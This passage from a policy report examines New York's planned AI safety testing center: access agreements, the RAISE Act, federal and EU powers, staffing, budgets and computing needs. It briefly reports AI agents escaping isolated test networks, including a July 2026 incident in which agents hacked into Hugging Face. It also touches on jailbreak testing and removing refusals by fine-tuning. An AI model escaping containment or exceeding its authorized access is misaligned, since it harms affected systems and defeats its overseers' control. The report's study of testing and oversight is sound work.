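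The administration narrowed CAISI's role further in 2026. In May, the Commerce Department removed its web description of the new testing agreements without explanation, according to Transformer. In June, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) added that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

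The pause either ended or never covered every model. NIST has since posted an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released as an open-weight model on 16 June, a week after the Journal's story. In April CAISI had evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open-weight Chinese model. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office defended CAISI as a trusted resource for American developers and praised its public comparisons of Chinese and American models. The public therefore learns much more from CAISI about foreign models that anyone can download than about the American models that only CAISI and a few others can test in depth.

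The public learns of UK AISI's findings partly through the developers. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses discovered by UK AISI and none discovered by CAISI. CAISI may have found weaknesses and reported them privately. A company that publishes an outside tester's findings in its own document controls the wording and context, even if it reports each finding accurately.

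The public descriptions of these agreements don't specify whether companies may review drafts. It would be reasonable to let a company correct factual errors and remove details that would help an attacker. A right to delay publication until after a launch is more troubling, and a right to block it would make the tester the company's contractor. American universities commonly let a research sponsor read a paper in advance and delay publication for a month or two, but don't let the sponsor block it. The New York center could adopt that rule before its first negotiation, when doing so would require no concessions.

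A secrecy agreement that restricts publishing can also make a university lose an exemption from American export rules. The exemption covers the results of openly published research, but not controlled technology that a company lends to the researchers. Earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Stan. If New York's center had been testing those models, it would have had to deny its foreign students and postdocs access to them.

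### Testing without permission

Until a company agrees, the center's researchers can run open-weight models, buy ordinary accounts and compare companies' published claims with how their products behave. They can do this work well and publish it without anyone's permission.

Jailbreaking, or getting around a model's safeguards, is riskier. Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers to deliberately bypass the model's restrictions to get harmful output unless the company has authorized it. OpenAI's terms also forbid bypassing protective measures. A safeguard evaluation consists largely of such attempts. A company could close the tester's account, and its automatic systems might do so before anyone there knew the account belonged to a university. Research programs that offer free credits make testing cheaper but don't necessarily waive the rules.

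*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. For the second promise, companies could rely on universities or other trusted intermediaries to vet the researchers. More than 300 people signed an open letter in support. The second promise matters more day to day because suing a professor would embarrass the company, while suspending an account attracts little attention and can end a study.

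The law gives researchers only partial protection. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it fits searching for software flaws better than trying to make a chatbot explain a poison. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a new exemption for research into AI models' trustworthiness, partly because it thought the researchers' difficulties came from account rules rather than copyright law.

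Trump's June order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers without authorization. The order is aimed at criminals, and a laboratory that lets a model attack machines on its own isolated network has the authorization it needs. But the order does not explicitly exempt researchers whose agent escapes from such a network, as agents from three of the largest developers did. A university should settle who is responsible for such an accident before it runs hacking tests.

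### One national body or fifty states

A company has good reasons to deal with a national body and turn down a state. Each new tester adds another place from which a model or a secret could leak, and a university is harder to secure than a classified facility. Supporting a test also takes staff time. If all fifty states wanted two weeks of help from one of the company's teams, that team would spend 100 weeks on each model. Agreeing to New York's request would also make it awkward to refuse California's.

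National bodies can also offer companies more in return. CAISI can bring in experts with classified knowledge of how foreign states attack computer systems or build weapons. A good relationship with Washington also helps a company that sells to the government or fears export controls. A state university can offer mostly its researchers' expertise. A company might also worry that the center's findings would reach DIGIT, which oversees the company in New York. New York's freedom-of-information law applies to SUNY, and although it exempts trade secrets, a company would have to trust officials and courts to apply the exemption.

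Some companies may agree anyway. They already give models to testers other than their home government. The European Commission confirmed on 1 June that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, according to PPC Land. The Commission has legal powers that New York's center lacks, so the agreement shows only that a company will work with more than one public body when it has a reason to. New York can offer credibility, because a favorable finding from professors the company did not pay is more convincing than the company's own test report. A company that expects stricter state rules might also agree so that it can help design the tests.

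New York could use its purchasing power to bargain for permission to test models. CAISI has an arrangement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, to support evaluations when agencies buy AI. New York could similarly make permission to test, including permission to attack the safeguards, a condition of its own contracts for AI products. Whether it could demand access from a company that sells it nothing depends on its legal powers.

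A company would be most likely to agree to a modest first request. The center could ask for a research account with high usage limits and written permission to attack the safeguards of a model already on sale. The company would not have to reveal an unreleased product or hand over a version that answers dangerous questions. If several states accepted the same test results, the company would also have to support only one set of tests.

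## Whether New York can require companies to give access

New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, does not require any company to provide a model for testing. From 1 January 2027, it will require large developers to register with the state, publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. These are all duties to supply information. The act gives nobody a right to run or inspect a model, and it does not mention the Binghamton center. The state has a few indirect ways to get more than information, and two legislators have proposed a much stronger law. Compelling access would also meet federal opposition, which the center's current plans probably won't.

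### A narrower law than the one Hochul first signed

The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that legislators amend it. She objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

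The amended RAISE Act closely follows California's 2025 law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two states have identical requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. Companies can therefore use most of the same documents in both states.

The amended act, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, dropped a requirement that could have helped outside testers, though. The December version required large developers to keep records of their safety tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them, as JD Supra explained. Those records wouldn't have given the center access to a model, and it would still have needed permission to read them. But a tester with both the model and the records could have repeated a company's tests to check its published results.

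### Which companies and models the law covers

The act uses California's threshold for a frontier model, more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations in training, and counts later fine-tuning toward it. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or started training such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

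The act also requires smaller frontier developers to publish a basic report on each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But it lets the state attorney general seek penalties only from large developers.

The act applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. Any product on sale nationwide meets that condition. A model that a company uses only in its California offices might not, and such models can be dangerous. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Most of the agents were copies of an unreleased internal research model, according to *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026). If staff in a New York office used a model like that, the act would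 probably cover it.

Some of the act's exceptions help the center. The act exempts Empire AI, as well as New York's universities when they do academic research on AI models, so the center's researchers could train a large model without becoming regulated developers. Lending a model to someone mainly for evaluation also doesn't count as deploying it, so a company could give the center early access without having to publish its transparency report at that point.

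### What companies have to disclose

| Duty | Who has it | When | Who can read the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Review every year; publish major changes within 30 days | Anyone, apart from redactions |
| Transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | By the time of release | Anyone, apart from redactions |
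| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours | DIGIT and government bodies it chooses |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | DIGIT and government bodies it chooses |
| Registration, with owners and contacts | Large developers | By 1 January 2027, then at least every two years | DIGIT; the public gets a list of registered companies |

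The act defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. Bias, fraud against individual customers and bad medical advice mostly fall outside this definition, so the center would have to study them with little information from the filings.

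A large developer's framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the protections against them. Its transparency reports must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The company still chooses the evaluators, and the act sets no minimum amount of outside testing. A developer that gave no outside evaluators access would have to disclose that, which puts some pressure on companies whose competitors invite testers.

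The act also makes companies' own promises enforceable. If a developer's framework commits it to outside testing before every major release and it skips a test, the attorney general can sue. This is the closest the law comes to a right of access, but it depends entirely on what the company has written. Enforcement could also discourage such commitments, since a cautious lawyer will want the framework to promise as little as possible.

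The incident reporting requirement can leave out incidents that most people would consider serious. Most kinds of critical incident require a death or injury, or harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk. A model's deception of its developer can also count if the model subverts the developer's controls and the episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the developer was running a test designed to elicit such deception. If the Hugging Face break-in happened again in 2027, with no injuries and less than $1 billion in damage, OpenAI's duty to report it would probably depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI itself.

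### Whether the center may read confidential filings

The center can read the published frameworks and transparency reports like anyone else. Companies may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years, but the act gives DIGIT no express right to demand that text. Large developers don't automatically have to send DIGIT their frameworks either, though DIGIT may consider a rule that requires them to.

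The center has no right to see confidential filings. DIGIT may pass incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. Binghamton belongs to the state university system, so it may well qualify as one. Columbia and Cornell are private universities and probably don't, which would exclude the employers of both interim co-directors. DIGIT must also restrict internal-use reports to people authorized to know the information. It could perhaps name individual researchers as authorized advisers and bind them to secrecy by contract, but the act does not set out such an arrangement.

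Narayan argues that New York could share confidential safety reports with other states without new legislation, through a platform that financial regulators already use. If DIGIT has the discretion to share these reports with a regulator in another state, it should also have the discretion to share them with a campus of New York's own university.

These filings are exempt from New York's freedom-of-information law, and they stay exempt when DIGIT sends a report to another government body. That should ease one worry companies have about a public university. The exemption does not cover the center's own test results, which are not filings under the act.

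DIGIT can write rules to carry out the act, and may consider additional requirements to report or publish information. It could plausibly use this power to ask for test records, but requiring a company to give access to a model would be hard to describe as reporting. New York's highest court has also limited agencies' power to make rules. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), it struck down smoking restrictions because health officials had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. A company facing a model-access rule from DIGIT would almost certainly cite that case.

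### DIGIT and the attorney general

The RAISE Act provides for an office inside the Department of Financial Services that reports to the department's superintendent, and DIGIT serves as that office. The department regulates banks and insurers, and it can send examiners into a state-chartered bank to inspect its books. The act gives DIGIT no comparable power over AI developers.

On 21 September, Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, its deputy director for the RAISE Act. Spangler reported that Gilman is a technology lawyer who previously ran compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. A compliance lawyer is a sensible first hire because the law consists largely of filings. Department staff with experience in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and Hochul's office promised more full-time hires in the following weeks and months,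 according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). The state's technology and homeland security agencies also take part.

Large developers pay for this oversight through assessments that the department divides among them. From January 2028, DIGIT must publish an annual report with anonymous, combined information about incidents, along with any changes to the law it recommends. The center's test results could support those recommendations even if DIGIT had no power to act on the results directly.

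DIGIT can impose only small penalties itself. After notice and a hearing, it can charge a company $1,000 a day for failing to register or to correct false information in its registration, and recover unpaid assessments. A state spokesperson declined to describe the enforcement actions against companies that don't register, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), but the statute allows at least these two.

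The state attorney general can seek larger penalties, suing a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Grounds include failing to publish or file a required document, making false statements, and violating the company's own framework. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum first penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers it would be negligible. A public finding that a company had misled people about catastrophic risk would probably hurt it more than the penalty.

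On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will bring such cases. Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit will also help investigators elsewhere in the office and develop policy proposals. It was still hiring when it was announced, six weeks before the law takes effect.

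James has investigative powers outside the RAISE Act. Under a state law on repeated or persistent fraud and illegality, she can subpoena documents, which could include a developer's internal test results. If she sued, she could ask under New York's rules of civil procedure to inspect and test things in the company's possession. A judge could then allow experts, perhaps from the center, to run a model under a secrecy order. This route starts with a suspected violation and could take years, so it would not work for routine testing.

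Formal demands don't guarantee much cooperation either. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reported that SpaceXAI had responded to a subpoena but was unlikely to send anyone to the New York City Council's 5 October hearing on AI risks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all had representatives scheduled. The council's powers differ from the attorney general's, but either might have to take a company that resisted to court. Employees may provide information faster, and in September James's office publicized a portal where tech workers can report dangerous and possibly illegal AI development.

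### The proposed RAISE Act 2.0

State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the original RAISE Act, and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced the RAISE Act 2.0 at the end of October 2026. It would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years. Unlike the current law's revenue test, this spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that has not released a product.

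According to StateScoop, these companies would report every quarter on how much of their AI research they have automated. They would have 72 hours to report a significant rise in a model's risk or its ability to automate research. DIGIT could limit the computing power they use for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The attorney general could ask a court to stop dangerous activity, including by restricting a model's deployment in New York.

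The most important proposal for the center is that the state license independent "frontier examiners" to evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, supports the idea. He told StateScoop that outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face incident got only limited company information and a few days.

An examiner could audit a risk assessment by reading test records and interviewing engineers, without running the model. But to find out whether a reassuring score resulted from weak elicitation, the examiner would need to run the model, preferably a version without safeguards. The audits will be much more useful if the final law guarantees this access.

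To gain access, the center would have to become a licensed examiner, work for one, or persuade DIGIT to share the results. A license might make some companies less willing to lend the center models voluntarily.

New York may also be able to learn from Illinois, where a law with independent safety audits takes effect at the start of 2027, according to Chip Dispatch.

RAISE Act 2.0 is still a proposal. If the legislature doesn't pass it before the two-year legislative term ends in December, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January. Hochul, who has promised proposals of her own, suggested in September that the state could look into safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", a way to shut a system down.

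### What the European Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had much of the power that New York lacks. Under the European Union's AI Act, it can request documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

The Commission can evaluate a model only to check compliance when the documents it has received are not enough, or to investigate risks on the scale of the whole European market. The act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company could argue that this exemption covers an unreleased model, so CAISI's voluntary agreements may cover some models that the Commission cannot demand access to.

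In the EU, a developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

These powers are four months old, and by early December the Commission had not fined a developer under them. They may still have influenced companies before they took effect. Anthropic agreed to give the Commission access to Mythos in June, two months earlier, when both sides knew the Commission would soon be able to make legally binding requests. The New York center cannot count on a similar deadline in its negotiations.

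### The federal campaign against state AI laws

An American state that copied the European rules could face a legal challenge from the Trump administration. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. The order created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflict with that policy. It lists interstate commerce and existing federal regulations as possible grounds for a challenge. It also directs officials to identify state laws that may force AI companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order.

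The order doesn't cancel the RAISE Act. A president can have federal lawyers challenge a state law in court, but generally cannot override it without authority from Congress. The order can still put financial pressure on states. It tells federal agencies to consider attaching conditions to some grants, and states with AI laws the administration opposes might have to suspend enforcement to get the money.

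Congress has been less willing to help. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill, and an attempt to add preemption to that year's defense bill failed. Congress had passed no general preemption law by the November 2026 midterms, in which Democrats won both chambers. The outgoing Congress can still act before its term ends in early January. After that, a preemption bill will need Democratic leaders to bring it to a vote, and they would probably want federal safety duties in exchange. Trump could veto a bill that imposed more duties than he would accept. A deal is possible, but a law that overrides state rules without adding federal duties looks unlikely.

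A White House official told Spangler that conflicting state laws would hold back American innovation, which is the administration's main argument. "The most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy", the official wrote. Trump also argues that heavy regulation would help China. Hochul calls his approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions" and says the state has to protect its residents while the federal government does nothing. New York's legislators add that companies' voluntary disclosures are too inconsistent to protect the public.

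The complaint about conflicting laws is weak when applied to the amended RAISE Act, because New York copied so much of California's law. The states still set different deadlines for reporting incidents, 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. But New York's act lets DIGIT accept an equivalent or stricter federal reporting system in place of its own, so Congress could remove that difference without changing the rest of the law. The White House has a much better case against fifty separate access demands, each with its own tests and security rules. RAISE Act 2.0 would also let one state limit how much computing power a company uses for its research, which could affect customers everywhere.

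### Public testing and compelled access in court

A state can pay researchers to test publicly available models without regulating the companies that make them. Preemption displaces state laws that conflict with federal law, and a research grant imposes no duty on developers and doesn't limit what they can release. A company could still object that a tester broke its terms of use, but that would be a contract dispute. The center's testing of open-weight models and of models it reaches through ordinary accounts is therefore fairly safe from the federal campaign, apart from any pressure on its host universities' grants.

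A law that compelled access could be challenged on several grounds. Preemption is the least immediate, because no federal statute yet reserves model testing for the federal government. Trump's 30-day federal review is voluntary, and a company could in principle take part in it and also comply with a New York law. New York would have a harder time defending a demand for a model that the federal government had classified or restricted.

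Companies could also argue that New York was burdening interstate commerce. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. This ruling helps New York if it asks for access to models on sale there. A company's case would be stronger if the state required a test before the company could release a model anywhere, because judges would weigh a nationwide delay against New York's local benefit.

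A compelled-speech claim would be stronger against a requirement to write reports than against a requirement to give access to a model. In 2024 a federal appeals court in California blocked a requirement that online businesses write reports on how their services might expose children to harmful content. Developers could compare the RAISE Act's risk summaries to those reports, but courts allow many factual disclosures about dangerous products, and the ruling does not bind courts in New York. A company that lets a tester run its model does not have to express an opinion. The state would be examining how a product works, although lawyers might argue that the model's code and output are speech.

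Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state their ingredient lists, which it could then publish. The judges treated the loss of secrecy as an unconstitutional taking of property. New York could reduce this risk by testing models on the company's own servers and publishing results without revealing how the models work. It would also need to give companies a chance to contest a demand before they faced a penalty. The Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule in 2015 because hotels had no chance to contest a police demand for guest records before being penalized for refusing.

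New York could more easily defend requiring companies to permit testing as a condition of state contracts, because a company that objects can decline the contract. In his December order, Trump told his advisers to draft a federal law preempting state AI rules, but to exempt lawful state rules on government purchases and use of AI.

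## Staff, money and computing power

UK AISI is much larger than the New York center, though their headcounts are similar. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff. The New York center has "more than 80" scientists, but they keep their jobs at other institutions and will give the center an unstated part of their time.

### What the 80 researchers add up to

Newsroom America's *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director* (2026), which is based on a Columbia announcement, describes a center that will "draw on" the expertise of more than 80 researchers, but does not give their hours. Comparing this group with a payroll requires converting their time to full-time equivalents. If 80 researchers each gave the center half a day a week, they would equal eight full-time people. One day a week would make that 16, and two days 32. These fractions are assumptions, but two days a week would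 be a lot for a professor who also teaches and runs a laboratory.

Eight employees would be easier to assign to an urgent test, but the network covers more specialties. If a test raises an unusual question about chip security or cryptography, someone in the network probably works on it, whereas an eight-person team would have to look for outside help.

The center's leaders are also part-time, in effect, because Wing and Morrisett have kept their university posts, each of which is normally a full-time job. On 24 November, Keswani (2026), in *Jeannette Wing, executive vice president for research, named co-director*, still described Wing's post as interim. The "new co-director" in a Binghamton headline carried by Targeted News Service the day before was therefore probably Wing or Morrisett, rather than a permanent leader.

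The center does not appear to have announced any full-time research hires. In January SUNY promised to search for leaders and "affiliated faculty", and Pipe Dream, Binghamton's student newspaper, reported that the university would look for staff too. Binghamton University also wants to bring postdoctoral fellows and graduate students to its own campus, so the center should eventually have a core of people in one place. American universities usually advertise professorships in the autumn, interview over the winter and have new hires start the following August or September. Professors hired in the current round would therefore arrive in the second half of 2027, although the center could hire engineers and postdocs sooner.

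### Staff at the national institutes

UK AISI says its technical staff include senior alumni of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister on AI. Geoffrey Irving is now its chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield is its research director. The figure of 100 excludes policy, operations and strategy staff, some of whom came from the prime minister's office and the national security agencies.

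In July, Transformer reported that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI. CAISI would have had roughly 30 people if that ratio was based on UK AISI's technical staff of about 100, and more if it was based on UK AISI's whole workforce. Either way, CAISI is small for a federal office. New York's 80 researchers could come close to its size in full-time equivalents, but only on generous assumptions about how much time they spend on the center's work.

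CAISI's headcount may also leave out people such as guest researchers, who usually stay on another employer's payroll, much like New York's professors. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites experts to join as guest researchers or through ordinary federal hiring, among other routes. Smith (2026) reported in March that CAISI was looking for experts as its work under the White House's AI Action Plan grew.

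Pay makes recruitment difficult for all three bodies. In 2025, UK AISI advertised technical jobs at about £65,000 to £145,000, which is high for the British civil service. Most US federal pay scales stopped at about $195,000 that year. Leading AI companies were advertising research jobs at more than $300,000, excluding shares. Public bodies therefore have to attract people who want the work enough to take a large pay cut, or who can afford to do it for a couple of years, and UK AISI has evidently hired quite a few.

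CAISI has had more trouble keeping its leaders. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The director, Collin Burns, had worked at Anthropic. Сизов (2026), in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, relays a Washington Post report that officials pushed him out for that reason, while the administration was fighting with the company. His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned after about three months, and CAISI confirmed his departure on 20 July, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

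Burns's removal gives any candidate from a frontier AI company reason to wonder whether the next political quarrel will end their job.

CAISI may also lose three of its remaining senior officials, whom the administration planned to move to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarized a report in The Information. They would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited to help manage CAISI six months earlier. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The three would be a tenth of CAISI's staff of 30. They might win CAISI more attention and money from inside the White House, as some people told the Associated Press, but they would have less time to run tests.

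### New York's money

The donors' $30 million is for operations, so it can pay for staff, but Binghamton University has not said how many years it has to last. If it lasts five years, the center would have $6 million a year, enough for 24 people at an assumed cost of $250,000 each per year. Over ten years, it would have $3 million a year, enough for 12 people.

The $250,000 is also an assumption, and it has to cover pension contributions, health insurance and other employment costs as well as salary. If those costs add 40% to the salary, the salary itself would be about $179,000, which is good for Binghamton but would be unattractive to an engineer at OpenAI. The calculation also assumes that the whole gift is spent on staff. If a quarter went on travel, software, events and fees for using commercial models, the gift would support 18 people for five years instead of 24. The center has already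 held a three-day summit, which Binghamton University planned to pay for with center funding and support from Secunda and the state.

It is unclear whether the $25 million for a building and equipment was enacted by the legislature specifically for the center or came from funds SUNY already had. Early in 2026, Binghamton's FAQ called it a "proposed" investment from the governor and the legislature, although SUNY's January release had already presented it as an investment by SUNY. By November, *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* listed an "initial" $25 million SUNY research investment and, separately, state operating and capital support. The November wording suggests that SUNY has committed the money, but none of these descriptions identifies an appropriation for it.

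The other state support could matter more. If the state pays some of the operating costs every year, the center can outlast the gift, and the estimate of 24 people would be too low. But the November account doesn't include the amount or the number of years. The governor's next budget proposal, due early in 2027, may include both.

The center's temporary building is at 4736 Vestal Parkway. Binghamton wants more state money for a permanent one on campus, so the $25 million may not cover a new building, or the university may expect to spend much of it on equipment. A research group that works mostly at computers can use borrowed offices for years. The temporary building becomes a problem only if the center wants to handle secret material.

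### Budgets in Washington and London

Congress gave CAISI, the federal government's main AI testing body, $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop. The assumed operating budget of New York's new center, $6 million a year, is more than half of that. The $6 million excludes the shared computing and the salaries that the center's 80 researchers draw from their universities. CAISI also has support outside its budget, since it can borrow experts from other federal agencies.

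Other published figures for CAISI's budget are a little higher than $10 million. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put the operational budget at $15 million in May and argued that this was too little for CAISI's tasks under the AI Action Plan. The extra $5 million may come from outside the annual appropriation. Reporters disagree about how far CAISI's funding is behind UK AISI's because they use different figures for CAISI. UK AISI has £66 million per financial year, or about $88 million at an assumed rate of $1.33 to the pound. That is nearly nine times $10 million and almost six times $15 million. Transformer evidently used the larger CAISI figure when it reported "almost six times", while the Associated Press used $10 million and put the ratio at about eight.

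Even money that Congress has approved can reach an agency slowly. In June 2026, more than eight months into the fiscal year, the executive branch was still reviewing NIST's spending plan for that year (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*).

Congress may raise CAISI's budget. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the office in law. House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would do this by amending a 2020 law on federal AI research. FedScoop reported that the committee's vote was unanimous and that the bill provides $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks CAISI will need closer to $100 million, which would put its budget slightly above UK AISI's. A bill of this kind normally sets a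 ceiling on spending, and Congress must still vote for the money separately. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January.

OpenAI has joined calls for more CAISI funding, according to ABC News, perhaps because one good federal tester would suit it better than many state ones.

In Britain the companies have gone further and contributed money. UK AISI runs the Alignment Project, which gives grants for research on keeping advanced AI safe and under human control. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported that OpenAI was giving about £5.6 million and Microsoft an additional sum, bringing the fund to more than £27 million. The fund was already supporting 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI's share is about a fifth of the total, which creates a conflict of interest because UK AISI also tests OpenAI's models.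 The conflict is mild because, as far as the announcement shows, the money goes to research grants and not to the testing teams. New York's arrangement looks less conflicted, because its named donor doesn't make frontier models.

### Empire AI and Britain's national computers

New York's strongest resource may be computing power that the center doesn't have to buy. Its researchers will use Empire AI, which has grown into a $500 million initiative. The consortium's first machine, Alpha, began work in late 2024 at the University at Buffalo. CNYBJ, a central New York business journal, described it as a smaller version of the final supercomputer. Alpha uses Nvidia's H100 processors, which AI companies bought in huge numbers to train their models. In 2025 the state announced Beta, a larger second machine with newer Nvidia processors.

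The center will have to share the machine with other users in the consortium. SUNY's January release lists ten members, including Columbia, Cornell, New York University, the City University of New York, the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and SUNY. If the members had equal shares, SUNY would get a tenth of the machine for all its campuses, including Binghamton. Researchers working from Columbia or Cornell could apply for time through their own universities. Member universities have typically chosen among their researchers' projects through internal calls for proposals.

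Queuing for computing time suits a scientist with a year-long project better than it suits a testing body, because a company might offer a model for only two weeks and at short notice. According to the launch accounts, the researchers will get computing from Empire AI, but the accounts don't mention a reserved share or priority in the queue. An agreement that let the center use, say, 32 processors at a few days' notice would probably be more useful to it than a larger allotment of ordinary time. Secunda, as chair of Empire AI's board, is well placed to arrange one.

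UK AISI lists priority access to national computing worth more than £1 billion among its resources. Britain's largest public machine for AI research, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia processors. UK AISI shares it with researchers across the country, but priority access means that urgent tests don't have to wait for other research, such as climate modelling.

### Whether a large open model fits

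New York doesn't need a computer as big as Isambard-AI to run the largest open-weight models. To run a model, a computer has to hold all its parameters in fast memory. Kimi K2, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Moonshot in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, which take up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. The more precisely each parameter is stored, the more memory it takes.

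| Bytes per parameter | Memory for a trillion parameters | Processors with 80 gigabytes each | Processors with 192 gigabytes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 gigabytes | 25 | 11 |
| 1 | 1,000 gigabytes | 13 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 500 gigabytes | 7 | 3 |

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and manufacturers usually put eight in one server. Two servers have 1,280 gigabytes, so the one-byte version fits with about 280 to spare. The model needs the spare memory to keep track of the text it has read and written so far. A long task, or many attempts at the same time, can fill that memory quickly, and the tester then adds a third server or runs fewer attempts at once. Rounding the numbers can also make a model slightly worse, so a tester who runs the half-byte version to save money should check that rounding hasn't lowered the scores.

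Retraining a model takes much more memory than running it. Adjusting every parameter to remove a model's refusals takes about 16 bytes per parameter with a common method, because it stores corrections and running averages along with the weights. A trillion-parameter model would need 16,000 gigabytes, the memory of 200 H100 chips. Other methods need less memory because they leave the original weights alone and train a small set of additional ones, which is often enough to remove refusals.

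### Why testing is cheaper than training

Testing a model takes far less computation than training it, mainly because developers train on trillions of tokens and a test uses far fewer. Tokens are pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. Testing also takes less computation per token. As a rule of thumb, producing a token takes two arithmetic operations per parameter, while learning from one takes about six because the computer must also work out how to change each parameter.

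Suppose a developer trains a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 2 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, operations, just above the RAISE Act's threshold. If a tester then has the model make 10,000 attempts at various tasks, writing 50,000 tokens in each, the model writes 500 million tokens, which takes about 10<sup>21</sup> operations. Training the model took about 120,000 times as many operations as this fairly large test.

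Many recent models, including Kimi K2, use only a small part of their parameters for each token. This reduces the computation needed for training and testing by a similar factor, but the whole model still has to fit in memory. Testing can require more computation when agents run for days and reread long records of their work, but only an extremely large test would require nearly as much as training.

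A university consortium can therefore afford to test an open-weight frontier model thoroughly, even though it could never afford to build one. But Empire AI's computing power doesn't help much with closed models, which stay on their makers' servers, and doubling it wouldn't give the center any more access to them. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, the 500 million tokens in the example would cost $10,000, which the center could pay many times over. It would still need local machines to run the simulated networks that a hacking agent attacks and the software that grades answers, but these don't require a supercomputer.

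### Clearances, secure rooms and weapons specialists

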